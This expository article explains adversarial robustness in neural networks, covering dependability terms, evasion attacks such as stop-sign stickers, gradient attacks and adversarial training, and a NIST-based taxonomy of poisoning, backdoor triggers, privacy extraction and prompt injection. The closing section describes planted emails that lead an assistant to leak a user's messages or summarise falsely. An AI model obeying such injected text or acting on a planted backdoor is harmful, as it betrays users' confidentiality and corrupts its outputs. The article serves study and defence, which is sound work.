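# Adversarial robustness as a reliability property of neural networks, and its place in AI security and assurance

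## Reliability, safety and security: the basic terms

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the correct output on every input that a specified attacker could substitute for the original. Researchers study it because neural networks that do well on ordinary data can fail badly on inputs that someone has altered to cause errors, often in ways that would not confuse a person. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a sign-reading network report a speed limit. An *evasion attack* alters the input to a trained model to make the model err, and an *adversarial example* is an altered input that succeeds.

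Such failures concern both reliability engineers, who ask how often and why a system fails under stated conditions of use, and security engineers, who ask what an opponent could make the system do. The two groups use many of the same words, such as fault, integrity and robustness, but not always with the same meanings, so the terms need to be defined first.

### What a classifier does

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The picture is represented as an array of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each label. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people often read them as the model's confidence. The label with the highest score is the prediction. If f<sub>θ</sub> stands for the network, x for the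 picture and y for the true label, the network is right when f<sub>θ</sub>(x) = y.

θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Developers collect pictures that people have labelled, called the training data, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the parameters until most of the network's predictions on those pictures match the labels. They keep other labelled pictures out of training to use as test data. The network's test error is the share of test pictures it gets wrong, and its test accuracy is the share it gets right.

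In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built a network of this kind for American road signs and named it LISA-CNN after the public dataset that supplied the pictures. They kept the 17 most common of the dataset's 47 signs. The network had a test accuracy of 91 percent, or a test error of 9 percent. For one photograph of a stop sign with stickers on it, taken from five feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the network narrowly predicted "Speed Limit 45", which scored 0.39, over "Stop", which scored 0.30.

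Test error is an average over images from the same source as the test data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, warn that learned functions can fail in ways this average does not reveal. LISA-CNN, for example, correctly labelled every unaltered stop sign in its physical trials, but the right stickers changed its answer from almost any viewpoint.

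### Service, failure, error and fault

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to give accidents and attacks one set of terms. Their work goes back to a committee on terminology that two professional bodies formed in 1980. They start from a system with a boundary. Everything outside the boundary that interacts with the system, including people and the weather, is its environment.

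A system's *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is supposed to do. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Avižienis and colleagues measure this departure against the function rather than the written specification, because specifications can be wrong. This matters for learned classifiers because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels are stop signs.

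An *error* is the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never cause one, because the system may overwrite the bad value or have a second component that catches it. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that reflects the judgement needed to identify it. Faults can be inside or outside the system boundary. An external fault usually does damage only where the system already has a *vulnerability*, "an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system". A vulnerability can stay dormant for years until some input activates it.

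The same paper defines the qualities that a user may want from a system:

- Reliability is continuity of correct service. Engineers who put a number on it give the probability of correct operation under stated conditions of use.
- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
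- Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information.

The first four, together with maintainability (the ability to undergo repairs and modifications), make up *dependability*. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. *Security* combines availability, integrity and confidentiality, but does not include reliability or safety. In this definition, availability counts only for authorized actions, and an "improper" alteration means an unauthorized one. These qualities can conflict, as with a car that cannot leave the garage, which is very safe but unavailable.

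### Malicious faults and robustness

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints, including when the fault arises, whether it is inside or outside the system boundary, whether nature or a person caused it, and how long it persists. They find 31 combinations likely to occur. The viewpoint they call *objective* separates attacks from accidents. Malicious faults are human-made faults "introduced with the malicious objective to alter the functioning of the system during use". The attacker may want to disrupt the service, access confidential information or modify the system. They call a malicious fault from outside an attack, the usual term in security.

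People would ordinarily call this "intent", but in the taxonomy that word distinguishes an honest mistake from a deliberate bad decision by someone who means no harm.

Avižienis and colleagues define *robustness* as "dependability with respect to external faults". They treat it as a secondary attribute, one that describes how a system reacts to a specific class of faults. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names the class. The definition also doesn't specify the objective behind a fault, so it covers both hailstorms and sabotage.

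Adversarial robustness fits this scheme, with the faults limited to changes that a specified attacker could make. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a system has the attributes of dependability only in a relative, probabilistic sense, because no system is ever totally reliable or secure. Adversarial robustness, taken literally, is stricter in that it requires the correct output on *every* input the attacker could produce.

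### An altered sign and a snowy one

A driver-assistance system might have a camera, a sign classifier and a controller that brakes for stop signs. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the classifier could return "Speed Limit 45" and the car would drive through the junction.

In the taxonomy's terms, the vulnerability is an internal fault in the learned function, introduced unintentionally during development. The altered sign is a malicious external fault. The wrong label, now part of the system's internal state, is the error, and not stopping is the failure.

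Whether an event in the chain counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. To an engineer responsible only for the classifier, the wrong label is already a failure, because the label is the service that the classifier delivers to the controller. In the taxonomy, the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. The chain also continues beyond the car, because a car that fails to stop is an external fault for the traffic around it. Much confusion about whether a network has "failed" comes from this choice of boundary. A high rate of wrong labels does not by itself show how often the car fails to stop.

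Eykholt and colleagues provide measurements for the first links. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers to push the network towards the label "Speed Limit 45", fixed it to a real stop sign and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and ran the network on every tenth frame. It labelled 84.8 percent of those frames "Speed Limit 45". They counted an altered picture as a success only if the network had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same position, which is a sound way to establish that the stickers caused the error.

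A real car might combine several frames by majority vote before acting. This redundancy can stop an error from becoming a failure, but it would probably not help much against an attack that succeeds on more than four in five frames.

However, the researchers built the classifier themselves and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the rate at which LISA-CNN gave the attackers' chosen label fell to about 70 percent. A car also first needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) challenged the original result on that ground. Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved method that did fool a detector. None of this work measured whether a production car would fail to brake.

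In another case, the sign has no stickers and nobody has touched it, but wet snow has stuck to its face and the classifier again returns a speed limit.

| Link in the chain | Sign with an attacker's stickers | Sign under snow |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The learned function maps some readable stop signs to the wrong label | The same |
| External fault | Human-made and malicious | Natural, so without any objective |
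| Error | The label "Speed Limit 45" inside the system | The same |
| Failure | The car does not stop | The same |

Only the row for the external fault changes. The 2004 categories fit a little loosely here, because they describe natural faults as hardware faults. The nearest case they list is noise entering through an input line. Ordinary graffiti falls between the two columns, because a person caused it but did not intend to affect passing cars.

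*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on traffic-sign pictures with graded amounts of snow, in which the performance of conventionally trained classifiers dropped significantly as the snow got heavier. An attacker can also use snow deliberately. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) pasted computer-generated snow patches onto Street View photographs of five signs, using a search to find the position that most misled a LISA-CNN classifier. Nine patches and five signs gave 45 combinations, and all but two produced a wrong label. The classifier variously labelled the stop sign as two different speed limits, a yield sign and a warning of signals ahead.

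The experiment shows that the same picture could come from either column of the table. Etim and Szefer note that in winter it is hard to tell an intentional obstruction from an unintentional one. An investigator who had only the camera's recording could confirm that the label was wrong and still be unable to say whether there had been an attack. The experiment is weak evidence about real winter roads, however, because it used only five digitally edited photographs and searched for the worst place to put a snowball, whereas windblown snow is not placed to cause errors.

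### Whether intent should matter

Engineers have good reason to ignore intent when they measure and manage such failures. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down. A self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign whatever removed it, and since no sign detector is perfect, its designers must also plan for misread signs. On this view, engineers should focus on keeping errors from leading to failures, and the origin of the fault hardly matters.

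Some safety engineers reason similarly. Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that safety and security professionals share the task of preventing losses. *SAFE and Secure* presents a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways a system could do harm) in which analysts separate an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. For traffic signs, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, want statements about robustness to unexpected events, both natural and induced.

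Snowfall does not depend on a network's parameters, so a manufacturer can estimate how often its cars will meet a snowy sign. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate because an attacker chooses the sign and the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues put their stickers where a preliminary analysis had found the network most easily misled, and a pattern that would almost never occur by chance could then appear at every junction on a route. Precautions also differ. A car can switch off a driver-assistance feature when it snows, but stickers cannot be forecast in the same way. Even Leveson (2020), who proposes a single definition to cover both safety and security, holds that neither is equivalent to reliability.

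The 2004 taxonomy allows both positions. Under it, requirements should state an acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of faults in a given environment, so a specification could set one limit for failures caused by weather and another for failures caused by attack. It is unclear whether anyone could check the second limit. Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus on measures of dependability and security, and the conference slides *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, list unified measures for malicious and non-malicious faults among the topics still needing discussion.

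They explained that some evaluations had no accepted basis in probability theory. Their examples included security against intentional faults, as in the sticker case, and safety with respect to accidental development faults. The weakness that a network acquires in training is an accidental development fault, and it is present in both the sticker and snow cases.

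## What an evasion attack is

The stickers on the stop sign came from a search for a change that stickers could make and that would cause the classifier to label the sign differently. Every evasion attack is a search of this kind, whether the attacker alters road signs, emails or computer programs.

As before, f<sub>θ</sub> is the trained classifier, x an input and y its true label. The perturbation set S(x) contains every changed version of x that the attacker could substitute for it, along with x itself. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds an x′ in S(x) for which

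f<sub>θ</sub>(x′) ≠ y

and x′ is then an adversarial example. The network is adversarially robust at x if no such x′ exists. An attacker who will settle for any wrong label is making an *untargeted* attack. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong label t, so that f<sub>θ</sub>(x′) = t. The sticker attack was targeted, with "Speed Limit 45" as t.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, note that many papers count x′ as adversarial only if the network labelled the original x correctly, while some count any change of label.

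One can also choose the error first and look for the smallest change that causes it. Szegedy and colleagues did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), to which researchers commonly trace the modern literature. For a chosen label t, they looked for the shortest change r such that f<sub>θ</sub>(x + r) = t and x + r was still a valid picture. This is hard to solve exactly in general, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's *loss* for t, a number that falls as the network's score for t rises, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) still presents the smallest-change problem as the general form of such attacks.

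### What the attacker may change

The perturbation set comes from the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness either can't be disproved by experiment or is trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap in a different picture or rewrite the network's parameters.

A *white-box* attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a *black-box* attacker does not but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues want designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows only a small, easily replaced secret, such as a key, to stay hidden. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker should know the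 network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and training algorithm, and be able to send queries.

For pictures, most papers define S(x) as everything within a distance ε of x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) covers the three usual distance measures. The L<sub>∞</sub> distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L<sub>2</sub> distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L<sub>0</sub> distance is the number of pixels that differ. These measures can rank the same changes very differently. In a picture of 1,000 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 1 is a larger change than changing every pixel by 0.1 under L<sub>∞</sub>, but a smaller one under L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>0</sub>.

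| Change to the picture | L<sub>∞</sub> | L<sub>2</sub> | L<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| One pixel by 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| A patch of 100 pixels, from black to white | 1 | 10 | 100 |

None of these distances measures how different two pictures look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same Euclidean distance from an original, but some look far more altered than others.

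### One step along the gradient

Spam filters were an early target. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a limited number of well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear filter. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and picks the label by whether the total is above or below zero:

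s = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b

Suppose the attacker can change each input by at most ε. Changes η<sub>1</sub>, …, η<sub>n</sub> shift the score by w<sub>1</sub>η<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>η<sub>n</sub>. Each term depends on only one change, so the attacker can maximise the shift by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Input i then contributes ε|w<sub>i</sub>|, and the total shift is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

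With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.02 per input, the score can shift by 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2. A picture that scored 1.5 in favour of the right label can therefore drop to −0.5 and get the wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction for each input, the typical shift would be about 0.06.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument to show that even very simple models are vulnerable if they have enough inputs. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit ε stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard image collection. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. The change is visible, but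 they report that people read such digits without difficulty.

A neural network has no single list of weights. It does have a *gradient*, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. For small changes the gradient plays the part of the weights, and developers already compute gradients with respect to the parameters in order to train the network. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* takes one step:

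x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss for the true label and ∇<sub>x</sub> is its gradient with respect to the input. With ε = 0.007, the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can record, the attack changed the label that a large photograph classifier gave a picture. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

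Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first presented in 2013. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of such attacks, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords to a file was enough to evade a linear detector.

### Repeating the step

For a linear classifier the single step is the most damaging change possible within the L<sub>∞</sub> limit. For a network it is only an approximation, since the gradient changes as the input moves. *Projected gradient descent* recomputes it along the way:

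1. Start from x, or from a random point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result has left S(x), replace it with the nearest point inside. With an L<sub>∞</sub> limit, this just means cutting each pixel's change back to ε.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The difference can be large. In a teaching exercise in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on one small digit classifier with 98.63 percent accuracy on unaltered test pictures. At ε = 0.15, one step cut its accuracy to 60.20 percent and twenty smaller steps cut it to 32.47 percent. Both attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each picture, so the gap comes from the search alone.

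Such a search could still stop at a point that is bad for the network but not the worst. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist, so a failed search does not prove that no attack can succeed.

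### Training on attacked inputs

*Adversarial training* uses the attack to improve the network. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each input with the worst loss in its perturbation set:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>x′ ∈ S(x)</sub> L(θ, x′, y) ]

E is the average over inputs and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and attacks the next batch using the new parameters.

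If the inner loss were close to zero for every input, no permitted change could cause an error. But the developer has only the search's estimate of this maximum loss, and only for the training data. An estimate that is too low makes the network look more robust than it is.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation, training a network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits altered by the one-step attack. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though its average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4 percent. Mądry and colleagues trained with the repeated attack, and their networks kept more than 89 percent accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they kept 46 percent. Networks had to be considerably larger to withstand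 attack than to classify ordinary pictures well.

### Attackers who cannot see the gradient

Most attackers do not have a copy of the model. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sorts attacks on malware detectors by whether the attacker can obtain the whole model, a score for each file, or only a verdict of malicious or benign. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by altering the inputs slightly and recording how the score changes. An attacker who sees only verdicts can keep modifying the file until the verdict changes.

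Sometimes that takes very few tries. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across each digit and sent the altered image to the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry's group had published, without using any knowledge of its parameters, architecture or training data. The median number of queries before an error was six. This does not contradict the 89 percent figure, because the lines changed the images well beyond the perturbations the network was trained to resist.

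An attacker can also do without queries, because adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an input made to mislead one model also misleads another trained separately. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access to its gradient and sends the result to the target. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* describes attacks of this type on PDF detectors. Transfer is less effective than direct access. Mądry and colleagues' networks kept more than 95 percent accuracy on MNIST and 64 percent on CIFAR-10 against transferred examples, both higher than under white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the converse does not hold.

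### Why adversarial examples exist

Transfer has also been the hardest fact to explain. The first guesses at a cause were overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data) or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If either were the cause, separately trained networks should have different weak spots.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, so many tiny shifts should add up in networks as they do in the worked example. On this account, different models trained on similar data learn similar weights, so a change that fools one also fools the others. In one of their tests, when a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier both misread an altered digit, the two gave it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that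 linearity explains every mistake.

Later measurements went against the literal form of the idea. Many networks are built from linear pieces, with a different linear formula in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions between ordinary pictures and their adversarial versions. If the linear account were exact, the path between them would stay within one region, but it crossed many, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more than random directions did. The loss can still rise fairly steadily along such a path, which may be why the one-step attack works as often as it does. "Locally linear" is still only a rough description of how a network behaves, and these measurements don't support it as a description of the network's structure.

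The linear account also does not explain why training settles on weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature correlates positively with the label. It is *robustly* useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has picked the worst x′ in S(x) for every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

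Suppose a certain pixel is 0.01 brighter than the midpoint in pictures of one class and 0.01 darker in pictures of the other. Changing the pixel by 0.02 can make it match the other class. A network could identify the class very accurately by combining a thousand such pixels, and ordinary training, which rewards only accuracy, does not discourage it from using them.

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, chose another class at random, say cat, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though people still see a dog. A new network trained only on such pictures classified 63.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing.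 In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong partner, so all the altered dogs carried the same wrong label, and a network that relied on visible dog features would misclassify real dogs. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The small changes must therefore have carried information that holds for ordinary pictures.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mostly features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with substantial robustness. Transfer is also consistent with this explanation, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features. Among five architectures, the ones that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

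Later work narrowed the claim without overturning it. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them, so some adversarial examples are not features in this sense. Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features leaking into the altered pictures. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed partners, where robust features mostly indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues cite both results and accept that other causes may exist. Other explanations treat adversarial examples as a consequence of ordinary errors on noisy inputs.

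It is also disputed whether these features are real properties of the things in the pictures or artifacts of how people collect and process images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats this as a problem in the philosophy of science. It describes an experiment in which people matched the machine's labels well above chance for two types of adversarial image, so the patterns are not always meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disagrees that the features are real, but still describes the feature account as a good explanation of why adversarial examples exist and transfer.

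The two main accounts are compatible, since the worked example attacks a nearly linear sum of many fragile features. If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, the development fault behind these failures is an incomplete specification rather than a mistake in building the network. The network did what its training rewarded, and nobody had specified that it should ignore patterns people cannot see.

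### Hard cases for the definition

In a patch attack, the attacker sticks a brightly printed square on an object. The pixels inside the square can take any value and the rest stay the same, so the change is large in L<sub>∞</sub> but modest in L<sub>0</sub>. The definition covers this attack as long as S(x) contains every version of x with such a square in it. The definition becomes less informative as the square grows, because a patch that covers the whole object removes the evidence any classifier would need to recover the right label.

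**A rotated or shifted picture.** Moving a picture one pixel to the side is barely noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual distances. If the picture is made of one-pixel black and white stripes, the shift reverses every pixel. Cullen and colleagues also note that distance-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Defining S(x) by angles and offsets instead solves this, and an attacker can then search S(x) without a gradient by trying angles and offsets one after another.

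A large enough change to an image can alter its true label, as when a handwritten 3 is changed into an 8. A network that then answers "8" is right, but f<sub>θ</sub>(x′) ≠ y still holds, because y is the label of the original. This definition relies on every input in S(x) having the same true label as x. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points, and copying is reliable only when the points are close together. A more careful definition would compare f<sub>θ</sub>(x′) with the true label of x′, but somebody would then have to supply that label for every image the search tries. This is one reason researchers keep ε small.

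**Malware that must still run.** An attacker who modifies a malicious program needs the new version to still do its damage, however far it is from the original. S(x) is therefore the set of programs that still work, which is easy to describe in words but very hard to write as a formula. Attacks on PDF detectors usually only add content to the file, and sophisticated malware can encrypt its payload and vary the code that decrypts it. The attacker wants malicious programs to look harmless, and usually gains nothing from making a harmless program look malicious.

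The general definition covers all four cases if S(x) is chosen correctly for each. But a computer can search S(x) without a person checking what the picture shows or whether the program runs only if S(x) is limited to inputs within a small distance of x.

### Do small distances describe real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that this convenience has misled the field. They found well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real system whose attackers face those rules and could not find a compelling example.

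The real attackers in their survey have other constraints, and none of them has to stay close to a given starting point. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs the fight to remain watchable, but can crop the video or film it off a television, because the viewers want the stream to get through. A spammer can compose a message from scratch. People on a watch list who want to get past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that a guard would not find suspicious, and the group can send whichever member looks least like their photograph on file. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

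They also describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the input wrong anyway. Against the road-sign network of the previous section, with its 9 percent test error, this would work about one time in eleven. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Robustness to small changes also need not extend to other kinds of change. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each digit, leaving the digit readable, the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified every one.

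Carlini and colleagues concede much of this. They call the small-distance threat model "highly limited" and add that attackers may have little financial motive to interfere with self-driving cars. They defend it because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the test is worth passing even though passing proves little. The threat model is also precise enough for different groups to check one another's claims. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one includes a section of his own in which he disagrees with his colleagues. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

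The argument from minimal tests is sound when the real attacker can make at least every change the small-distance attacker can. The video pirate can adjust any pixel, so a copyright filter that fails against tiny changes will fail against the pirate. The argument is weaker when the real attacker can make only some of those changes, even if other changes are available. A malware author who can only add content, or a vandal who has to work through stickers and a camera, cannot make arbitrary tiny changes to every input number, so a model might fail the laboratory test yet resist both of them.

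How much ordinary accuracy a designer should give up for robustness depends on who is expected to attack. Goodfellow's dissent includes a comparison from his work with Kannan and Kurakin in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified type were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. A designer using that threshold needs to estimate how often such attackers will appear.

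## How evasion differs from other attacks on AI systems

A designer has to decide which attacks count as evasion before estimating how often attackers will try it. An attacker might instead tamper with the training data, copy the model through its public interface, or hide instructions in a web page that a chatbot will read. Adversarial robustness helps against only some of these attacks.

### Where evasion fits in the NIST taxonomy

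*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems. It treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other media. Within each group, it sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

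Evasion happens at deployment, after training. It requires "testing data control", which despite its name means the power to alter the inputs that a deployed model receives. An attacker without a copy of the model also needs to send it queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. They place *gray-box* attackers, who might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data, between white-box and black-box attackers. Knowledge of the model affects how easily an attacker can find an adversarial example, but an attacker who finds one by guessing has still carried out an evasion attack.

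Vassilev and colleagues classify the goal of evasion as an *integrity violation*, meaning that the attacker makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. Avižienis and colleagues used "integrity" differently in 2004, to mean the absence of improper alterations to the system. Stickers on a stop sign don't violate integrity in that sense, because they leave the car's software and parameters unchanged. In the 2004 vocabulary, the system's bad performance is a departure from correct service, so an attack that security engineers classify under integrity first damages what reliability engineers measure.

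### Attacks on training

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the developer's optimisation procedure produces a bad model. Usually the attacker adds or changes some of the training data. In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the parameters instead, for example by sending malicious updates to a model that many participants are training together.

Attackers can sometimes get access to training data without much difficulty. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and replace their content.

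Poisoning can harm availability. In one early attack, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages blocked real mail, which made it useless. Developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning because the model's accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the model's answers on only a few inputs the attacker chose. Like evasion, it harms integrity, but the attacker does not have to alter the input that the model gets wrong.

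A *backdoor* combines the two approaches. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a chosen label. The network learns to associate the two, so it returns that label when shown a picture with the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. Some backdoors persist after a later user trains the model further.

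At deployment, a backdoor can look just like evasion. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attacks on face recognition. In one, researchers printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. In the other, they poisoned the training data so that physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings acted as triggers. In both cases, a guard could see a person in glasses whom the system had misidentified. But the printed frames exploited a weakness that training had left by accident, while the sunglasses triggered one that the attacker had put there. In the 2004 terms, the first weakness is an accidental development fault and the second is a malicious one.

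A network with a backdoor is not adversarially robust if the perturbation set S(x) includes pictures with the trigger. A test limited to tiny changes would probably miss the backdoor, because a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses changes many pixels. Inspecting the model may not reveal it either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary networks already rely on patterns that an attacker can exploit. A backdoor therefore differs from an ordinary weakness in how it got into the model, which someone who has only the finished parameters may be unable to determine.

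### Attacks that extract information

Privacy attacks harm confidentiality, and most of them need only query access. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A model's loss tends to be lower on records it was trained on, so a simple attack guesses "member" if the loss on the record is below a threshold. If the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess of "member" reveals a patient's diagnosis. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training records or estimate what fraction of them have some sensitive attribute.

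In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model to learn its architecture and parameters, which its owner wants to keep secret. The model may answer every query correctly during the attack, so a reliability engineer would record no failure.

Extraction still matters for evasion because it can turn a black-box attacker into nearly a white-box one. Vassilev and colleagues report theoretical results showing that an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model, but the attacker doesn't need one because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Researchers evaded the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, using a substitute model they had trained.

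### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Not every attack that works through a deployed model's inputs is evasion. In an *energy-latency* attack, for instance, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use unusually large amounts of time or energy. The answers may be correct, but they arrive late, so the attack harms availability.

Attacks on language models are harder to classify. A large language model takes text as input and generates more text. Its input often begins with a *system prompt*, in which the developer describes the model's task and limits. The user's message follows, along with any documents or web pages that the surrounding software retrieves.

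In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text into this input that overrides the instructions the model should follow. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in a document, email or web page that the model will read on someone else's behalf. A planted email could tell an assistant to forward the user's messages to the attacker (a loss of confidentiality), to summarise a source falsely (a loss of integrity) or never to use its search tool (a loss of availability).

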